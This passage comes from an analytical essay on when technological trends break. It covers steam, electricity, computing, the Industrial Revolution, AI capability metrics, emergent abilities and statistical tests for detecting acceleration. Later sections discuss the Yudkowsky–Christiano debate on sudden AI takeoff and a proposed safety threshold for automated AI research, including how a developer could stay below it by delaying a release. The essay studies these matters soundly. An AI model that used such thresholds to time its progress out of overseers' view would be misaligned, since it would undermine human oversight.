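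The growth of steam power shows no matching break. The historian John Kanefsky estimates that British steam power grew from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, 165,000 in 1830, 2.1 million in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. It doubled about every 14 years in the first interval, then every 13, 11 and 17 years, so its growth is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Steam contributed little at first because there was so little of it. In 1800, British waterwheels still supplied more than three times as much power.

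The cost of steam power was less steady. In Crafts's figures, running one horsepower for a year cost about £33 in 1760 and £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 as high-pressure engines spread. Over the whole period to 1910, the cost improved by an average of about 15% a decade, not far from the 20% that Andy Jones gives in his essay on horses, but it did not improve between 1800 and 1830.

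Electricity reached American factories with a similar delay. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reported in 1990 that electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. American manufacturing productivity grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David's statistical analysis attributed about half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

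He attributes the delay to the layout of factories. A steam-powered mill had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who first bought electric motors often used them to turn the same shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant replacing buildings that still worked, and few owners did so until electricity was cheap and the old plant had worn out.

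So factory productivity clearly changed slope four decades after the power station, without a comparable leap in motors at the time. David's statistical link does not prove that electricity caused half of the change, since assembly lines were also spreading in the 1920s. He was writing to explain why computers had not yet raised American productivity growth, which did pick up a few years later. Critics of the comparison pointed out that computer prices had fallen much faster than the price of electricity ever did, so similar delays need not have similar causes.

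Computing broke from its earlier trend around the Second World War, the economist William Nordhaus reported in 2007. He compared clerks adding by hand, mechanical calculators and electronic machines on standard sets of calculations, and found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing. Progress was slow with mechanical devices, and if nearly all the improvement came after 1940, performance doubled about every year and a half from then on.

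Ray Kurzweil fits a double exponential to much the same machines, which makes the 1940s part of a regular curve, while Nordhaus fits two exponentials with a break in that decade. Only a handful of machines date from the 1940s, so the data can't place the change very exactly. In both series, someone who had fitted an exponential to calculators before 1940 would soon have been badly wrong.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

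Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first thorough estimates of British national income for the period in 1962. Their figures showed a sharp acceleration around the end of the eighteenth century, which fit the popular idea of an economic take-off. In 1985 Crafts published much lower estimates, which he and Knick Harley later defended and refined.

| Period | Growth in income per person, Deane and Cole | Growth in income per person, Crafts |
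|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44% a year | 0.31% a year |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% a year | 0.17% a year |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% a year | 0.52% a year |

Average income rose by about 61% between 1800 and 1830 according to the older figures, and by 17% according to the revised ones. A person could easily miss the smaller rise amid wars and bad harvests.

Much of the revision concerned prices and weights. Cotton output grew very fast, so cotton's assumed share of industry has a large effect on the total. If cotton output grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%, total industrial output grows by 2.4% when cotton makes up 20% of industry, but by less than 1.4% when it makes up 5%. Harley argued that earlier indices had given cotton too much weight. He and Crafts concluded that rapid change was confined to a few industries while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

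Other historians thought the revision had gone too far. In 1992 Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals rest on poor data and miss changes in how people worked, including the growing use of women's and children's labour. In 1997 Peter Temin used trade data to test the claim that only cotton, iron and a few other industries had advanced. If that were true, Britain should have imported most other manufactures, but he found that it kept exporting many of them, which suggests that improvement was broader.

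Statisticians then looked for the break directly, mostly in annual indices of industrial output. In 1994 David Greasley and Les Oxley asked whether output returned to a fixed trend line after a shock or shifted permanently to a new path. They found that the effects of shocks died away before about 1780 and after 1851 but persisted in between, and took this as evidence of a distinct epoch. Crafts and Terence Mills preferred a trend whose growth rate rose gradually over several decades. Both sides analysed much the same reconstructed index. Historians had to estimate many of its early values, and a test for a sudden change can't recover detail missing from the index.

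More recent work dates one break much earlier. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 with a model that separates it from the effects of population change, since plagues raised wages simply by making workers scarce. They find no productivity growth before about 1600, then growth of about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade after 1810. By their estimates, the first of these two changes in slope came more than 150 years before Watt's engine.

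The slower estimates still show a break. At the 0.17% a year that Crafts gives for the late eighteenth century, income per person would take about 400 years to double. At his rate of nearly 2% for 1830 to 1870, it would take about 35. No single exponential fits both rates. In the revised estimates, the transition between them is slower and takes most of a lifetime.

### Feelings set against metrics

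The table pairs these measurements with how people reacted at the time, and omits cases that lack either one. For example, records of aeroplane speed begin with the Wrights, so their first flights had no earlier speed trend to break. Railways have plenty of testimony but no comparable trend here.

| | Trend continued | Jump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many people declared a break** | Penicillin (US syphilis deaths) | First Atlantic cable (message speed); atomic bomb (explosive power per weight) | Electricity (US factory productivity, decades later); computing (cost of calculation) |
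| **Few people did** | Steam before 1830 (total horsepower) | George Washington Bridge (longest span) | Industrial Revolution (British income per person) |

All six cells contain at least one case, though some placements are debatable. Newspapers hailed penicillin as a wonder drug for many infections, and deaths from syphilis measure its effect on only one of them. New Yorkers admired the George Washington Bridge when it opened, but they didn't see it as the start of an age. A few writers did notice the Industrial Revolution while it was happening.

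Major technologies often break from their earlier trends at some point. Among AI Impacts' 38 trends, 12 had a large, robust jump and 15 had a sharp change of slope. Even though the collection was assembled from suspected breaks, 18 had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Continuation is a much better forecast for any particular year than for a technology's whole life. For example, a forecast made each year that ocean crossings would get only slightly faster would have been right every year from the 1840s to 1918, and wrong in 1919, when an aeroplane crossed at four times the speed of the best liner.

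## Can the choice of measure create or hide a break?

The first non-stop aeroplane flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, would appear as a break on a plot of ocean-crossing speeds but not on a plot of aeroplane speeds. The scale of the vertical axis can matter as much as the choice of metric.

### Why rates of progress need more than a ranking

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as finishing places in a race do. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so the rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 30 to 40. But 2 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 1 degree, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as speed, has a true zero, so multiplication makes sense too. Someone who runs 100 metres in 10 seconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 20.

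An analyst who says that progress was faster this year than last is comparing the sizes of two steps, which requires at least an interval scale. Saying that a quantity grows by 50% a year requires a ratio scale.

Suppose the best AI system scores 2, 4, 16 and 256 in four successive years. Progress seems to be accelerating sharply. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the scores into 1, 2, 4 and 8, which still shows acceleration. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which shows steady progress. All three series rank the systems identically, so if the original scores were meaningful only as rankings, the data would give no reason to prefer one series over the others.

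Some claims remain true after this kind of rescaling. A system passes a given level on the same date in all three series, so an ordinal scale is enough to date a threshold effect. A sudden leap is still a leap, and if the rate of progress doubles overnight, it doubles at that moment on any smooth rescaling. But developers release models weeks or months apart, which makes a sharp corner hard to tell from a gradual bend. The size of a leap in years also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data, as with the second Atlantic cable.

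### Does AI capability have a scale?

Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same gain in AI capability (*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026). If he is right, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall are poorly defined unless they refer to a particular metric.

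Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. The score measures how well people answer those questions, and maths ability is broader. People with higher scores usually have greater ability, but the gaps between their scores may not match the gaps in their ability. Using the odds of winning a game doesn't solve this, even though odds form a ratio scale. The best chess programs practically never lose to people, yet Lewis doubts that this makes them thousands or millions of times better at chess.

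Percentage scores can also hide steady progress. On the S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a model whose estimated capability rises at a constant rate, one unit at a time, might score 50%, then 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3.

The ECI corrects for this, but the S-curve is an assumption. According to Lewis, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fit Epoch AI's original data just as well. He considers this a minor problem, because replacing every model's score with its rank barely changes the chart.

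That resemblance also worries Lewis because progress on a chart of ranks depends on how developers release their models. If one developer had a model far better than any other and all its rivals had given up, releasing it at once would raise the record by one place, while releasing it as 100 small upgrades would look like an unprecedented burst of progress. The ECI doesn't have this exact flaw, but it depends on benchmarks that researchers design to separate the models available at the time. Lewis suspects that changes in the benchmarks explain the apparent speed-up of 2024.

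### The same results as a line and as an explosion

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. The two charts largely show the same thing, because a fixed gain in ECI points multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Lewis finds a similar relationship in METR's data, where solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

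He then takes the horizon literally as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. That gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one version upgrade would be larger than all earlier progress in computing and AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. In METR's task suite, it corresponds to solving about 8% more of the tasks.

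Lewis admits that the comparison is partly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any metric that keeps doubling will gain more in a period slightly longer than its doubling time than it gained in all the time before.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long tasks take people, rather than from AI progress. As tasks get harder, the time people need tends to multiply. A schoolchild might answer a times-table question in seconds but need years of study before attempting one from a mathematics doctorate. If human time doubles with each equal step in difficulty, an AI system that steadily improves in the difficulty of tasks it can handle will show an exponential time horizon.

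There is still a good case for taking the horizon at face value. Employers pay for much of their labour by the hour, so a system that can complete jobs twice as long may be doing work worth twice as much. Hours also have a true zero and a meaning outside AI research. On this view, plotting the horizon on a logarithmic scale hides how much is changing.

The weak point is inferring useful work from task length. An AI system that can complete eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a day. Lewis notes that horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while the results of METR's studies of software engineers ranged from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He also thinks coding agents transformed programming without a visible break in the horizon trend.

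He considers economic data the least bad alternative, because people already know why they care about income and unemployment. But measuring in money doesn't show which trend will last. One reader of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* remarked that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### How a scoring rule makes a jump

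Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and the chance of success is the same at each one. If failures are independent and the system can't correct them, its chance of completing the task is

success = (reliability per step)^50

The system completes the task 0.5% of the time at 90% reliability and about 60% of the time at 99%. In the table, the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task with an even chance of success |
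|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.625% | 99.4% | 73% | 111 steps |

A plot of reliability would show progress slowing down. A plot of success on the task would show almost nothing for a year and then a rapid rise, while a plot of task length would show exponential growth. A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At 90% reliability, a system that attempted 100 such tasks would more likely than not score zero.

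A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly as a model gets larger, while the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses that threshold.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack but larger ones have. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until models reached a certain size, then rose well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. If such abilities appear without warning, nobody can predict what larger models will do by extrapolating from small ones.

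Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often produced the jump. Many tasks gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. In long arithmetic, for example, every digit has to be right, so each digit acts like one of the 50 steps. When they gave partial credit or used larger tests, much of the suddenness disappeared. They did not rule out genuine discontinuities, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out.

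Later work found cases that this explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Besides accuracy, it used the probability assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities assigned to all the options. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and a model that gives the correct one 100% scores 0. Because both metrics are continuous, they can show progress before a model starts choosing the right answer.

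All three metrics improved markedly only after the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. So the all-or-nothing scoring of each question can't fully explain this. But the loss can fall smoothly past that level, which would make the improvement a threshold effect rather than a break in the loss itself.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which jumps remained after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and his colleagues used to look for emergence. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so dividing the gain by the step gives an emergence score of 8.5. That is below the threshold Schaeffer's team used, although the last step looks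 like a jump.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous discontinuities during training in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the growth of its vocabulary. A change in scoring can't easily explain why these measures all shifted together, but the result may not apply to larger models.

Another objection is that the smooth metric isn't always the one that matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a score means for mastery of the task. A bank gains little from a program that gets nine digits of every ten-digit payment right. The jump in fully correct payments is real and important to the bank, even if the reliability of each digit stayed on trend.

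### Smooth metrics found in hindsight

Someone who tries enough metrics can usually find one that stayed smooth. Suppose each of 20 plausible metrics independently has a 30% chance of staying on trend through some major change. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9%. People looking for breaks can make the same mistake. If they run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Real metrics often move together, so these figures overstate the problem, but they show why it matters who chose the metric and when.

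Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about this in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually and have large economic effects before any system could transform the world overnight. In one version of his forecast, the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. He reasoned that when many people invest heavily in improving something, they find the easy gains early, which leaves fewer large ones for any single project. On his account, AlphaGo could leap ahead because individual programmers had done much of the work on Go until a large laboratory took it up.

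Yudkowsky replied that some part of every process is continuous, but it may not be the part that matters. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 if k is 0.999, and grows by about the same factor if k is 1.001. So a small, smooth rise in k can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

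This example also supports Christiano's view, because physicists knew about k before they built a working reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago took measurements as they added each layer to their reactor and could predict when it would sustain a chain reaction. The harder case is a process for which nobody yet knows the equivalent of k. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Yudkowsky's objection that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, but not at the time.

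GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can be described as both a continuation of a trend and a break from it. Its error in predicting text was close to the existing trend. Many people wanted to know which new abilities the next larger model would have, but nobody could predict that from the trend.

Christiano named some metrics and offered to bet on them. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. He thought machine translation earned about $100 million a year and that this would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. For Go, he proposed tracking playing strength against time or research spending. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two years.

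Christiano and Yudkowsky each described evidence that would favour the other's view. Christiano said it would be surprising for someone to spend $1 billion on a technology and then suddenly earn $100 billion a year from it. Yudkowsky agreed that if the world economy grew 10% a year, clearly because of the spread of AI, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as sharp advances of the kind gradualists fail to expect. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky hadn't made forecasts precise enough to take credit for predicting them.

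The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is hard to settle because both would extrapolate many short-term trends the same way. A sudden transformation of the world would most clearly support Yudkowsky, but it would come too late to be a useful test. Christiano's position is easier to test, but only on the metrics he named. A looser claim that some smooth metric always exists would be compatible with almost any outcome.

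### Naming the metric first

Anyone looking for a break should therefore name the metric and its scale, and say why the metric matters, before seeing the new data. They should also write down which trend they expect to continue and how large a departure from it would count as a break. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends checking the units first, and suggests tracking specific milestones or comparing sample outputs instead of reducing everything to one number.

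The description of a time horizon needs to include the required success rate. In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest value it had published at the time. But the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which was similar to earlier models and below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Whether the model appeared to be an advance therefore depended on the success rate chosen.

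The horizon estimate also depends on the fitted curve. Lewis reports that if all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are changed to successes, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Other modelling choices have smaller effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10–15%. With a four-month doubling time, that reduction equals less than a month of progress.

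## How soon could a real break be detected from inside?

Once an analyst has chosen a metric and written down its trend, noise is the remaining obstacle. The detection delay is the time between a break and when the data can show it. The false alarm rate is how often a test indicates a break when none has occurred. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real break.

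### When is a new data point a jump?

A single observation can reveal a jump if it lies further from the trend than noise would plausibly take it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far that is for the cost of a technology. They treat the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock:

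y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, an analyst averages the yearly changes over the past m years and adds τ such changes to the latest value. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ accounts for new shocks before the forecast date. The term τ²/m accounts for uncertainty about the drift, since the effect of an error in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. In a five-year forecast based on five past changes, the two terms are equal.

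Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and K was 0.15. For a forecast one year ahead, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(1 + 1/33), or 0.152. The expected price for 2014 was $0.74, with a range of two standard deviations either side running from $0.55 to $1.01. A fall in price would have been surprising only if it exceeded a third in one year, which would have put the price about three years ahead of the trend.

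By the same calculation, the smallest noticeable jump is about one year of progress for transistors and about eight years for aluminium. A jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts calls substantial, would therefore stand out in the first annual figure for any of the three. Jumps are harder to spot in a short record, because the analyst also has to estimate K from very few numbers. With five past changes instead of 33, a new point must be about 50% further from the forecast to be equally surprising.

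Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign, so they cancelled out less often than independent shocks would.

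Allowing for this barely changes forecasts one year ahead, but it changes longer-range forecasts a lot. For example, the probability that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 rises from about 1% to about 5%.

An analyst who sees a technology depart from both Wright's law and a steady trend over time has little more evidence of a break than one who checked a single rule. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, whatever the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two rules. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

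The 53 records include some real breaks, but forecasts improved as the researchers used more history, up to the 16 years they tested. If slopes changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

### How long does a change of slope take to show?

A change of slope is harder to see because at first it barely moves the metric. Suppose a capability index has risen 15 points a year for long enough that the old slope is known almost exactly, and then the slope changes. Developers release ten record-setting models a year, evenly spaced, and each model's score scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points.

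A single model more than 4 points above the old line, or just over three months ahead of schedule, would already suggest a jump. To measure the new slope, an analyst fits a line to the models released since the break. Its standard error is

scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the average release date)

After six months there are five models, released 0.1 years apart. Their squared distances from the middle date add up to 0.1, so the standard error is 2/√0.1, or 6.3 points a year. After twelve months the sum is 0.825 and the standard error falls to 2.2. The table shows what multiple of the old rate the new rate would have to be for the difference to reach two or three standard errors.

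| Time since the break | New models | Standard error, points a year | Two standard errors | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 6.3 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 20 | 0.8 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

A test with a 5% false alarm rate usually requires a change of about two standard errors. But an acceleration of exactly the size in the table would pass the test only half the time, since noise is as likely to lower the measured slope as to raise it. Progress would have to speed up 2.2-fold for an 80% chance of detection within six months, and 1.4-fold for the same chance within twelve.

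An analyst who is sure that no jump occurred can estimate the new slope more precisely, because the new line must start where the old one ended. This cuts the standard error to 2.7 points a year after six months and 1.0 after twelve. Three models released over about three and a half months could then be enough to detect a 1.7-fold acceleration. The assumption is risky because a single lasting jump would look like a steeper slope.

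The example also assumes that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the previous one. If the shocks accumulated as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, so that a lucky breakthrough lifted every later model, the standard error after twelve months would be 6.3 points a year instead of 2.2. A year of data would be no more informative than six months of data with independent deviations. A metric made of records probably lies between the two cases, since a new record can't fall below the old one.

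Another reason slowdowns are harder to detect is that the slope of a record can't fall below zero, while progress can speed up by any factor. If the rate halved to 7.5 points a year, the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors after six months, well within the noise, and 3.4 after a year. Even a complete stop would produce a difference of only 2.4 standard errors after six months.

### What if nobody knows the date of the break?

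The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. An analyst fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of observations, then

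F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients (a second slope and a second starting level), and the 4 is the number of coefficients in the two lines. Suppose there are 50 models, S₁ is 225 and S₂ is 190. F is then about 4.2. Without a break, F would exceed 3.2 only 5% of the time, so the test indicates a break.

That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the highest F is more likely to get a high F by chance. The tests overlap, because moving the date by one model changes little, but the false alarm rate is still far above 5%.

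In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published stricter thresholds for such a search. For a model with two coefficients, F has to exceed about 5.9 in a large sample, so 4.2 would no longer be enough. If only one coefficient can change, the change has to exceed about three standard errors instead of about two. His thresholds don't apply exactly to a line fitted against time, but searching raises the threshold there too.

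Such searches usually leave out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to only a few points can have almost any slope. With five years of data, this rule excludes the latest nine months. The standard search is therefore unsuitable for someone inside a possible break, who most wants to know about those months.

Repeating a test whenever new data arrive increases the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many metrics does. Monthly tests share most of their data, which limits the increase, but a year of them is still much more likely to produce a false alarm than a single test.

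### A trial on simulated AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their benchmark-stitching method could detect an acceleration. They simulated a history in which AI capability rises steadily, then speeds up on a chosen date, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. Each simulated model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores very close to 0% or 100% and estimated the models' capabilities from the rest. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

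When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on how long it took to detect. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time than a twofold or an eightfold one. This may be because very fast progress takes models beyond the range that benchmarks can measure. METR has the same difficulty with its longest time horizons.

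The method's short delay comes with frequent false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling were under way in 10 out of 100 situations and the method always caught it, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The researchers call their detection rule ad hoc and recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

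On real data, the method placed a bend in March or April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 a year after it, a 1.95-fold speed-up. This fell just short of the researchers' twofold threshold, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. The difference between 1.95 and 2 is too small to matter, but because of the method's false alarm rate, a result on either side of the threshold would need support from other evidence. The timing also doesn't quite fit the most obvious cause, the first reasoning models, which appeared several months later.

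### Why must the baseline stay fixed?

An analyst who keeps updating the trend can miss a very large acceleration. Suppose an index gains 15 points in the first year and its rate of progress rises by half every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with year 0 | Compared with the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | |
| 1 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 33.8 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
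| 3 | 50.6 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 75.9 | 5.1 times | 1.5 times |

An alarm set to sound when progress reaches twice the previous year's rate would never sound, even after progress had become five times as fast. Using twice the year 0 rate as the threshold instead would set off the alarm in year 2.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a fixed baseline for this reason. They propose a common rule for judging when automated AI research has become fast enough to require extra safety measures. A developer crosses the threshold if a new model makes progress at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months. They measure the rate as

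(new score − earlier score) / (new release date − earlier release date)

where both models come from the same developer and both set a record for it. The scores come from the ECI or a similar index.

The researchers derived the rule from the developers' policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to two years of progress in one year. Five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than normal. Twice the normal rate for a year also produces 12 extra months, so they treat the two as equivalent.

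They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 just over four months earlier, so Anthropic's models had improved at a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates was 2.66, well below five.

The same scores show how a moving baseline can make an acceleration look smaller. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months later, the rate was 53.9 points a year. That is 3.3 times the fixed baseline, though the interval is too short to meet the three-month condition. It is only about 1.5 times the rate from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which was about 35 points a year.

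A fixed baseline still requires choosing which years to use. Anterola and colleagues mention both 2018 to 2024 and 2024 alone. If progress sped up during 2024, the choice has a large effect. With Ho and colleagues' two slopes, five times the earlier rate is 1.8 capability units a year, and five times the later rate is 3.4.

The proposed rule would rarely raise a false alarm. In the example, with a trend of 15 points a year and a scatter of 2 points, a developer's score would normally rise 3.75 points in three months and would have to rise 18.75 to cross the threshold. The noise in the two scores has a combined standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a false alarm would require an error of 15 points, or more than five standard deviations.

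However, a lasting doubling would never cross the threshold either, even though Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as serious. The rule also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, and it measures past progress, because the gain took place before the new model could help with research. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could stay below the threshold by delaying a release.

### Why is levelling off so hard to see?

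Early data say very little about where growth will stop. In the simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, a quantity x approaches a ceiling L and its growth rate falls steadily on the way:

growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

At 5% of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 95% of its original rate r and has fallen only slightly behind an exponential that started from the same point. The lag is log2(1/(1 − x/L)) doublings. The last column of the table gives this lag in time for a metric that originally doubled every four months.

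| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Lag behind the exponential, in doublings | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.07 | 9 days |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 18 days |
| 25% | 75% | 0.42 | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 4 months |
| 75% | 25% | 2 | 8 months |

These lags are small compared with the measurement uncertainty. A time horizon that had reached half its ceiling would be only one doubling behind the exponential, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, spans 3.7 doublings. Results from a series of models can narrow the uncertainty, but one or two recent results can't distinguish the curves.

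A logistic curve is the easy case, because three perfect measurements would determine its three unknown numbers, including its ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* shows that this depends on assuming the right formula for the slowdown. Some S-curves slow down gently from the beginning, but others grow exactly like an exponential until some obstacle appears. In the second case, even perfect early data contain no information about the ceiling. For example, the first buyers of a new product may be enthusiasts who behave quite differently from later customers, so their purchases reveal little about how many people will eventually want it.

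Knowledge from outside the data sometimes gives the ceiling anyway. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and measurements of how many others each patient infects can give a lower ceiling. It's still hard to predict when the growth will level off. A chart of the West African Ebola epidemic in *Exponentials are scary* (Freeman, 2015) stops at the end of 2014, when cases in Sierra Leone seemed to be doubling about every month and a half. New cases in Liberia appeared to be slowing, but nobody could tell from the chart whether the slowdown would last. In 2015 the totals levelled off in the three worst-affected countries.

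### A doomsday forecast that stayed on schedule

The forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026 shows how long a level can hide a change in growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about five and a half years.

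The table compares the formula's mid-year values with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions. The growth columns give the average yearly rate since the previous row.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Actual compared with formula | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above | | |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.32 | 4% above | 2.3% | 1.8% |
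| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.15 | 12% below | 3.2% | 1.4% |

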